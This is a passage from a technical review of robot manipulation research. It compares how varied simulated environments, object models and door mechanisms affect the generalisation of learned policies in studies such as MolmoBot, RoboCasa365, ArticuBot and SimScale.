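MolmoBot's simulated results suggest that unfamiliar shapes cause many more failures than unfamiliar images. The full policy picked up 93.5% of objects in a test with a few familiar classes and 66.8% in one with a much wider range, although some of the objects in the wider test may be hard for any policy to grasp. When the developers switched to a more realistic renderer, which the policy had not encountered in training, success fell by less than three percentage points. Placing the outside camera at random made almost no further difference.

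The arm also starts within reach of the object, so the floor plan doesn't affect the grasp. For the arm, environments differ mainly in the surface under the object, the things around it and the background. The layout matters much more when a robot has to search for an object, which may partly explain why SPOC benefited from training in more houses.

MolmoBot's training may also have varied how each house looked. The program can change the surface textures and changes the lighting from one episode to the next, so a policy trained in fewer houses still sees a wide range of colours and shadows. Choi and colleagues varied the lighting but not the background of a scene, so new backgrounds came mainly from new scenes.

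### Five, 25 and 2,500 kitchens

Nasiriany and colleagues tested how the number of training environments affects performance in RoboCasa365. They generated synthetic demonstrations of 17 single-skill tasks in 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens, apparently the same number for each set, and trained GR00T N1.5 on each set. They then tested the policies in ten new kitchens, both directly and after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task from those kitchens.

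| Training kitchens | Floor plans | Styles | Success without fine-tuning (%) | Success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 29.6 | 53.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 39.6 | 56.7 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 44.7 | 62.4 |

Two thirds of the improvement without fine-tuning came from the step to 25 kitchens, which added styles but no floor plans. In RoboCasa365, new styles bring different fixtures and appliances as well as different colours, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

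Increasing the number of kitchens a hundredfold, from 25 to 2,500, raised success by only 5.1 points. Each score comes from about 500 trials, so a difference of this size could be chance, but a similar rise of 5.7 points after fine-tuning makes a real effect more credible. In Khanna and colleagues' navigation experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on scanned homes removed the advantage of one synthetic training set over another.

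GR00T's vision and language encoders stayed frozen throughout. Additional environments can therefore be useful even with a frozen, pretrained encoder, although such an encoder could still reduce their value.

Training in 2,500 kitchens did not prepare the policy for changes that were missing from those kitchens. When Nasiriany and colleagues slightly shifted the cameras of their most extensively trained policy, its success on multi-step tasks it had practised fell from 40.6% to 28.8%. MolmoBot, which had trained with randomly placed cameras, lost almost no performance in the comparable test. Varying the camera directly seems to protect better against camera changes than adding kitchens does.

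### Thirty-two real rooms

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the number of real-world training environments. In 32 places, people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The objects were the same in every place. The researchers trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places and tested each policy five times in each of eight new places. Testers scored each step of the task, for a maximum total of 1.

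Scores in new places rose as the number of training places increased, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. Adding demonstrations from the same places soon stopped helping, and policies trained on half the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. Every place had the same objects, so new objects cannot explain the improvement. Adding rooms can therefore help a robot learn to handle objects, at least when the training set starts with very few rooms.

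Lin and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, training on up to 32 objects in one environment. Eight training objects were enough for scores above 0.8 with new objects, and 32 were enough for scores above 0.9. Scores rose more slowly when environments were added, so unfamiliar rooms seemed harder to handle than unfamiliar objects. MolmoBot reached the reverse conclusion.

The difference may arise because Lin and colleagues tested new bottles after training on bottles, most of which call for a similar grasp, while MolmoBot's objects come from thousands of categories and call for many different grasps. Lin and colleagues also trained each policy on one task with a few thousand demonstrations and fine-tuned its pretrained vision encoder. Such policies have more to gain from additional rooms than MolmoBot, which used a frozen encoder and 50,000 demonstrations.

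### SAGE: new objects for one task, new rooms for another

In *SAGE*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) chose what to vary according to the task. Their language-model agent designs a room, generates its objects from text descriptions and loads the result into a physics simulator to check that nothing falls over. For a fixed arm that puts a mug in a bowl, they varied the objects, using 264 object models and over 28,000 demonstrations. For a wheeled robot that picks up a cola can from one table and carries it to another, they regenerated the room and everything in it that the task did not involve, producing 50 scenes and nearly 50,000 demonstrations.

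Success rose in both tasks as the data grew, but the number of demonstrations grew along with the number of objects or scenes, so the curves don't show which of them helped. A comparison with the planner that produced the demonstrations is more useful, because the planner knows where everything is and has learned nothing from the training scenes. Any drop in its success therefore measures how much harder the new scenes are. The table shows success rates in simulation, in percent.

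| Task | Planner, training scenes | Planner, new scenes | Policy, training scenes | Policy, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug into bowl, varied objects | 65.3 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| Fetching a can, varied rooms | 68.4 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 46.0 |

In the mug task, the policy lost 13.4 points in new scenes and the planner lost 7.6, so the new scenes' greater difficulty explains only part of the policy's loss. In the fetching task, the policy lost 8.6 points and the planner lost 15.6, so the harder scenes could explain the policy's entire loss, and there is no sign that it overfitted to its 50 rooms. Each test used only three new scenes, though, so a few awkward furniture positions could have shifted the results.

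Xia and colleagues also trained a fetching policy on the same number of scenes and demonstrations, but took the objects from a library instead of a generator and did not check the scenes for physical stability. This policy succeeded in 14.4% of attempts in new SAGE scenes, compared with 46.0% for the policy trained on SAGE's own scenes. The scenes' content therefore mattered a great deal even when their number stayed the same, although the experiment does not show which of the two changes was responsible.

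### Reconciling a rising curve with a flat one

The experiments on the number of environments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Experiment | Environments compared | New objects to handle in new environments? | Vision encoder | Training | Effect of more environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tabletop scenes | 1 to 50 | Yes | Updated | Reinforcement learning | Large gain, then a plateau |
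| RoboCasa365 kitchens | 5 to 2,500 | Yes, fixtures and appliances | Frozen | Imitation | Large gain, then a smaller one |
| Real rooms | 1 to 32 | No | Updated | Imitation | Steady gain |
| MolmoBot houses | Large numbers | No, the program inserts them separately | Frozen | Imitation | Little change |

The training method cannot fully explain this, because policies trained by imitation improved in both RoboCasa365 and the real rooms. The frozen encoder cannot fully explain it either, since GR00T's encoder was also frozen. Choi and colleagues found that freezing the vision encoder lowered their policy's success by a few percent, but they did not test whether freezing it changed the benefit of adding scenes.

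New objects probably account for much of the gain in Choi and colleagues' experiment, but they aren't necessary for a gain, because success also rose in the real rooms with the same objects. Success rose in Korniak and colleagues' single-object runs too. Those runs used MolmoSpaces homes, so those scenes differ enough from one another for the first few to improve success.

This leaves the range of numbers as the most likely main cause. Lin and colleagues found that scores followed a rough power law in the number of environments. A simple model shows how such a law could produce both a steep curve and a flat one. Let $S(M)$ be the success rate in new rooms after training in $M$ rooms, and let

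$$1-S(M)=b+c\,M^{-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the share of attempts that fail for reasons unrelated to the room, such as an awkwardly shaped object, and the last term is the share that fails because the room is unfamiliar. With the illustrative values $c=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, going from one room to 25 raises success by 32 percentage points. Going from 1,000 rooms to 10,000 raises it by less than one point, which is too small to detect reliably with 30 real trials or 1,000 simulated ones.

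Extending the MolmoBot experiment to far fewer environments could test this explanation. Policies would be trained in 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 individual rooms, with 50,000 demonstrations and the same object models each time. If the range of room counts explains the difference, success rates should rise steeply over the first few dozen rooms and then level off. Repeating the series with a trainable vision encoder would show how much a pretrained, frozen encoder reduces the early rise.

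A second experiment would keep Choi and colleagues' reinforcement learning and vary the number of training backgrounds, but always spread all 516 of their objects across them. If success in unseen scenes then barely depended on the number of backgrounds, the objects must have produced most of the original gain.

Both experiments should test each policy in many rooms. For the same effort, one attempt in each of 30 real rooms would show more about the value of varied environments than 30 attempts in a single workroom. At one or two cents per demonstration, each training set of 50,000 would cost only $500 to $1,000.

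## Doors, drawers and unfamiliar objects: tests of affordance learning

A robot can pick up many unfamiliar objects with a single rule, which is to close its gripper around any part narrow enough to hold. Opening a door or drawer is harder because the robot must also move the handle along the path that the hinge or slide allows. ProcTHOR's experiments did not measure this skill separately, but other researchers have tested it more directly, by having agents predict which actions will work on an object or by having robots open things they have not encountered before. The robots can now open many new doors and drawers, but almost all of these work the same way as the ones in training.

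### How an attempt becomes a label

An agent can learn affordances by trying actions and recording which ones work. Nagarajan and Grauman (2020), in *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, trained agents this way in simulated kitchens. Wulkop, Özdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map*, describe and extend this method. While the agent explores, a network learns from its successes and failures to mark the parts of the camera image where an action is likely to work. The agent uses the resulting affordance map to decide what to try next.

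Each attempt involves only one point on one object, but the network needs labels for whole images. Nagarajan and Grauman labelled everything within 20 centimetres of the point. With a cup, this also labels part of the table, and with a sofa it leaves most of the sofa unlabelled. Wulkop and colleagues attached the label to the object instead:

1. The agent tries to pick up or push an object, and the simulator reports whether the action worked.
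2. A 3D map, which stores each object separately and tracks it when it moves, records the result.
3. At the end of the episode, the program finds every image in which the object appears and labels all of the object's pixels.
4. The network trains on these images, and the new version replaces the old one if it predicts better.

After 400,000 steps, the program also labels objects that the agent has not tried, provided the network is confident enough about them. If $P_{95}(F_i)$ and $P_5(F_i)$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the network's predictions for the object in image $F_i$, the rule is

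$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_i P_{95}(F_i) > 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{if } \min_i P_{5}(F_i) < 0.1 \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This produces many more labels, but it can also turn a confident mistake into training data. Wulkop and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident.

### Five unseen living rooms

Wulkop and colleagues trained their agent in 25 of AI2-THOR's living rooms and tested the network in five others. They placed the robot in front of 236 objects in turn, had it try to pick up and push each one, and compared the results with the network's predictions. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions, and recall is the percentage of usable objects that the network identified as usable. The last row shows what a program would score by giving the same answer for every object, based on published results that imply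 the robot could pick up about 31% of the objects and push about 65%.

| Method | Pick up, accuracy | Pick up, recall | Push, accuracy | Push, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Grauman's method | 72 | 12 | 58 | 51 |
| No map, labels by distance | 69 | 3 | 76 | 91 |
| No map, labels by object | 75 | 30 | 72 | 60 |
| Object map | 81 | 47 | 61 | 43 |
| Same answer every time | 69 ("no") | 0 | 65 ("yes") | 100 |

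The map clearly helped the network predict which objects the robot could pick up, although the network still missed more than half of them. For pushing, the network trained with the map was less accurate than a program that always answers "yes". The network's positive predictions were usually right, but it made too few of them.

The test also covers only a small part of knowing how an object works. In AI2-THOR, an object's category determines whether the agent can push it or pick it up. A network can therefore do well by recognising categories and learning which actions the simulator's designers allowed for each. Wulkop and colleagues point out that whether a real robot can lift something depends on the robot's strength and gripper. They also left out opening, because their map can represent only rigid objects. The test used new rooms, but none of its objects had a mechanism to work out.

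### ArticuBot: following the arc of the hinge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ArticuBot*, trained a robot arm to open cabinets, drawers, microwaves, ovens, dishwashers and fridges. A program generated the demonstrations in simulation, where it knows the position of every hinge and slide. It grasps the handle and then moves the gripper so that it stays fixed relative to the door. If $T_{\text{door}}(\theta)$ and $T_{\text{grip}}(\theta)$ are the positions and orientations of the door and gripper when the door is open to angle $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ is the angle at the moment of the grasp, then

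$$T_{\text{grip}}(\theta) = T_{\text{door}}(\theta)\, T_{\text{door}}(\theta_0)^{-1}\, T_{\text{grip}}(\theta_0)$$

This produces an arc for a hinged door and a straight line for a drawer. It is the rule "pull the handle along the arc of the hinge" written as an equation. If a handle is 50 centimetres from the hinge and the door opens by 60 degrees, a gripper that moved in a straight line to the handle's final position would be almost 7 centimetres off the arc halfway through, enough to lose its grip or strain the door.

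The training set contained 42,300 demonstrations with 322 object models in varied positions and sizes, but no rooms. The policy receives the object as a cloud of 3D points, after a separate program has removed the background. A network then predicts where the gripper should go next. Each point $p_j$ on the object proposes a target at an offset $\delta_j$ from itself, and the network averages the proposals using learned weights $w_j$:

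$$\hat g = \sum_j w_j\,(p_j + \delta_j)$$

This network cannot rely on stored coordinates, because the target moves with the object. It also cannot look for a red wall, because the walls have been removed. ArticuBot therefore avoids both shortcuts by design instead of by training in varied scenes. In the real examples that Wang and colleagues show, the largest weights before the grasp were on the handle, although nobody had labelled it.

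In simulation tests on ten new object models, ArticuBot grasped the handle in 88% of attempts and on average opened the object 75% as far as the demonstration did. Simpler policies that predict each small movement directly stayed below 25% and hardly improved as the number of training models rose from 10 to 322. More varied objects helped only when the policy's design could make use of them.

Another comparison shows how much the gripper's path matters. Wang and colleagues kept the network that predicts the targets but replaced the one that controls the movements with a standard planner and controller. The average opening fell from 70% to 24%. When the arm had grasped the handle but failed to open the door, the gripper had slipped off in 97% of cases, probably because the controller did not follow the door's arc.

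ArticuBot, which was trained without any real data, was tested on 20 real objects in two laboratories and in several kitchens, lounges and offices. It grasped the handle in 78% to 90% of attempts, depending on the setting, and opened the objects 54% to 63% of the way on average. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to open new objects of familiar kinds from simulation alone.

ArticuBot also had to open a dishwasher whose appearance was misleading. Most dishwasher doors fold down, but this one pulled out like a drawer, and ArticuBot made more mistakes on such ambiguous objects. It had trained on both hinged and sliding objects, so only the use of a sliding joint in a dishwasher was unusual. The policy had probably learned to guess the joint from the object's appearance, which works only when objects that look alike open the same way.

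### A humanoid that opens doors

Doors between rooms often have a latch and a spring-loaded handle. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open such doors using ordinary camera images. Their generator varies the type of handle, the side of the hinge, the direction of opening, the size and weight of the door, and the resistance of the hinge and handle. The simulated latch holds the door shut until the handle turns. Each parallel simulation has its own door, and the paper gives ranges for these properties instead of a total number of doors. The only surroundings are a wall, a floor and one of more than 5,000 background images, so the robot does not train in furnished homes.

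Training had three stages. First, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning, with access to the exact position of the door and the contact forces. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from camera images. Finally, the student practised on its own, rewarded mainly for success, which raised its success rate from 50–70% to 81–86%. During this practice it learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had not demonstrated because it was given the handle's position and did not need to see it.

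Xue and colleagues also changed how much the doors' appearance varied during training. The table shows success rates in percent on new simulated doors with unfamiliar textures, over 120 trials per training condition.

| Surfaces in training | Varied lighting | Push, lever handle | Pull, lever handle | Push, bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | No | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random solid colours | Yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
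| 10% of textures | No | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of textures | Yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All textures | No | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All textures | Yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

As far as the paper describes, the doors' mechanics varied equally in every row. A policy trained only on grey doors had therefore practised with the full range of handles and hinges, yet it opened at most a fifth of the textured doors. Varied mechanics help little if the robot cannot recognise a handle in unfamiliar paint. The first few textures helped most, since training on all of them instead of a tenth added only 3 to 8 points when the lighting also varied.

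On real doors, the robot succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 80% for experts who controlled the same robot remotely and 60% for people with less than a day's experience. It was also 23% to 32% faster than these operators. The doors were new to the robot but belonged to three kinds it had practised on: push doors with a lever handle, pull doors with a lever handle, and push doors with a bar. It always started a metre away, roughly facing the door. Xue and colleagues did not train a version with only one type of handle or hinge, so it is unclear how much the mechanical variety helped.

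### MolmoBot's doors and a rare handle position

*MolmoB0T* describes training a wheeled robot with two arms on many more scenes. The training data included 79,000 demonstrations of opening doors in 15,100 environments, and 46,600 of opening 217 models of cabinets, drawers and appliances in 10,500 environments. The planner that made the demonstrations had information about each joint and moved the gripper along an arc or a straight line, much as ArticuBot's did.

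The developers tested the policies in new simulated scenes. A trial counted as a success if the robot opened the object to at least 67% of its range. Each policy received the target's location as a point marked in the first image. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Policy | Doors | Cabinets, drawers and appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on doors | 77.7 | – |
| Trained on all tasks | 70.2 | 25.2 |
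| Smaller model, trained only on opening | 58.8 | 21.8 |

Cabinets and drawers may have been harder because they vary more in shape and size, and 217 models may be too few to cover that variety. The task is also hard to demonstrate, since even the planner, given full information about the joint, succeeded in only about 25% of attempts.

The developers then tried the door policy on three real doors that had to be pulled, with three attempts at each. The robot grasped the handle in four of the nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five trials, including both successful ones, so the result is a poor estimate of how the policy would perform on a reliable robot. Faults cannot account for all the failures, however, because the robot also failed to grasp the handle in the four trials without a fault. In those trials, its base bumped into something, it reached the limits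 of its joints or it missed the handle.

Handle position may be part of the reason. Two of the doors had the handle on the right, which was rare in the training data, and the robot grasped it in only one of six trials. On the door with a more common handle position, it succeeded in all three trials. Nine trials are very few, and the doors also differed in texture and surroundings, but this is the pattern one would expect if the policy had learned to grasp handles on one side instead of learning a general rule for both. Training on fifteen thousand environments doesn't correct this imbalance if most of them have the handle on the same side. Xue and colleagues' generator, by contrast, includes hinges on either side.

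### SimScale: generating objects instead of scenes

MolmoBot's real-world success at picking up objects soon levelled off as the number of object classes grew. In *SimScale*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead varied the object models within a class. They trained a two-armed robot to put a pot on a cooktop, hang a mug on a stand, and put a phone charger in a drawer and close the drawer. All training took place in one simulated workstation with varied materials and lighting.

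For each type of object, a language-model agent studies pictures from the internet and writes a program with adjustable parameters, such as the height of a mug and the position of its handle. A second agent checks whether the program covers the common shapes. A third checks the object models for physical faults, such as a mug handle that is not a closed loop and so could not hang on anything. Other agents adapt one human demonstration to each object model, and existing software extends the adapted demonstrations to new positions.

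Dai and colleagues tested the policies on five sets of real objects per task, none of which had appeared in SimScale's training. With 10 models of each object and 1,000 demonstrations per task, the average score was 57.6%. With 160 models and 16,000 demonstrations, the score exceeded 96% in every task. The scores include partial credit, so a robot that hands the mug from one arm to the other but fails to hang it gets half a point.

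This rise can't be attributed to the number of models alone. Every model came with 100 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations also grew sixteenfold. The policies trained on 160 models also trained for 80,000 steps instead of 50,000, on objects with a slightly wider range of shapes. One could separate the effects by dividing the same 16,000 demonstrations among 10, 40 or 160 models.

Comparisons with a fixed number of models give clearer evidence that the objects matter. With 40 models of each type of object and demonstrations of the same quality, policies trained on SimScale's objects averaged 84.9% on real objects. Policies trained on objects from two other generators, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Articraft, averaged 43.4% and 36.6%. Those objects scored higher than SimScale's on a standard measure of variety, but many were unrealistic. When asked for 40 kettles, Articraft eventually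 proposed one with pyramid-shaped sides. Variety helps less if it makes the objects less like those the robot will handle.

Policies trained on SimScale's objects also did better than policies trained on objects from RoboCasa, a hand-made library, even in simulated tests on RoboCasa models that neither group was trained on. RoboCasa has fewer than 40 models per category, so Dai and colleagues added resized copies to reach 40. The strongest competitor in the real tests was *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds a filmed scene in simulation and generates variants of it. With 40 models each, SimScale led by 31.7 points, and by slightly more on objects that SimFoundry had not reconstructed. SimScale's program covers mugs in general, a wider range than variants of one filmed mug, which stay close to the original.

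Varying the scene can still help. Ranawaka and colleagues report that real-world success improved by an average of 17% with object variants, 21% with new arrangements and 40% with additional tasks. The object variants are designed to preserve affordances, so a drawer may change shape but remains a drawer. SimScale's drawers are similarly uniform, because Dai and colleagues asked for cabinets with two identical drawers and no knobs.

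### A rule or a large store of similar cases?

Most of these experiments tested new instances of familiar mechanisms, as the table shows.

| Study | Objects in training | Scenes in training | Test objects | New mechanisms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulkop and colleagues | Up to 50 categories | 25 living rooms | 236 objects in 5 new rooms | No, pushing and lifting only |
| Wang and colleagues | 322 models | None, objects stand alone | 10 simulated and 20 real new objects | No, but a dishwasher with an unusual joint |
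| Xue and colleagues | Doors sampled from ranges | A wall with varied backgrounds | New doors of three familiar kinds | No |
| *MolmoB0T* | Doors, plus 217 other models | 15,100 for doors, 10,500 for the rest | Doors and furniture in new scenes, and 3 real doors | No, but two doors with a rare handle position |
| Dai and colleagues | Up to 160 models per category | 1 workstation | 5 new sets of real objects per task | No |

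A robot that scores well on new instances may have learned a general rule, or it may be relying on many similar examples from training. If 160 training mugs cover the usual range of shapes, almost any real mug will resemble one of them, and the robot could succeed by slightly adjusting a familiar movement. That would be enough for most household mugs, but it would not show what the robot will do with an unusual one.

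Generators with named parameters make this easy to test. SimScale could train a policy only on mugs with low handles and test it on mugs with high ones. Xue and colleagues' generator has five types of handle, two hinge sides and two opening directions, which gives 20 combinations, though some make little sense. They could train a policy without levers on left-hinged doors that open towards the robot, but include levers, left hinges and pulling in other combinations. A policy that had learned how each part works should cope with the missing combination, while one that had stored a movement for each kind of door should do much worse. A similar test could reverse the hinge on an otherwise identical door, which MolmoBot's real-world trials did only by accident. Wang and colleagues moved only the handle in another simulated test, which shows whether a policy can find the handle but not whether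 it has learned how the joint works.

Misleading objects are harder to interpret. Let $x$ be an object's appearance and $m$ its mechanism, and suppose that each mechanism requires a different movement. A policy that chooses one movement from appearance alone can succeed with probability at most

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid x) \le \max_m \Pr(m \mid x)$$

If nine out of ten dishwashers that look alike fold down, a robot's best first attempt is to pull down, although this will fail on every dishwasher that slides. That failure is not evidence of memorisation, because a person would probably also pull down first, then feel that the door was not moving and try something else. The informative result is therefore the robot's response to that failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that giving ArticuBot a memory of its earlier movements would help with ambiguous objects.

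Current demonstrations give robots little chance to learn this kind of recovery. The planners behind ArticuBot and MolmoBot are given the details of every joint, so they don't pull the wrong way to find out how a door works. MolmoBot's demonstrations include retries, but only after the robot has missed or dropped something. Reinforcement learning could teach a robot to test how a door opens if the generator produced doors that look the same but open in different directions.

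When a door is locked, the robot should instead stop trying. ArticuBot's program discards demonstrations in which the door does not open far enough, and MolmoBot's discards those that keep failing. This removes faulty examples, but it also leaves out doors that stay shut even when the robot pulls correctly. Affordance maps have an advantage here because they use failed attempts as training labels.

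None of the four robot studies described here reports a test with a locked door or with a type of joint absent from training. A folding door would be a good test of an unfamiliar joint, because its handle follows neither a simple arc nor a straight line. A robot that had learned only those two paths would fail. One that pulled gently and followed the direction the handle moved could succeed, and would have learned a more general rule.

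### What the simulator leaves out

A robot trained in generated scenes can learn only about the contacts and materials that the simulator's physics represents. MolmoBot's simulator computes contact and friction, but *MolmoB0T* limits its tasks to rigid objects and objects with joints because soft materials and more complicated contacts remain difficult to simulate. Generating more houses would not teach the robot how a curtain or a rubbish bag behaves.

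Even with a hinge, small errors can matter more on a real robot than in simulation. One of the three real arms that Wang and colleagues used could not sense force or yield to it. If the policy turned slightly too sharply while opening a door, the arm pushed too hard against the hinge and stopped to protect its motors. This arm had the best grasping rate, at 90%, but the smallest average opening, at 54%. A softer gripper partly solved the problem. The surroundings also mattered, because neighbouring cupboards hid the sides of objects that had always stood alone in simulation.

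Simulating the robot accurately also takes work. Dai and colleagues weighed the parts of their robot's arms because the manufacturer's description did not give accurate masses for all of them. They then adjusted the simulated joints until they moved like the real ones. Still, in one comparison, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that completed the simulated tasks more than 95% of the time, but policies trained on the resulting demonstrations almost always failed on the real robot. Dai and colleagues observed that the programs paused unnaturally and often moved the arm when its camera could not see the object.

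Designers can add missing physics once they know what is missing. Xue and colleagues modelled the latch because a door's resistance changes abruptly when the latch releases, and a humanoid leaning on the door at that moment has to keep its balance. A fridge's rubber seal needs a similar model, with a force that holds the door shut and then suddenly drops. A robot trained only on freely swinging fridge doors might learn the correct arc but pull too weakly to break the seal.
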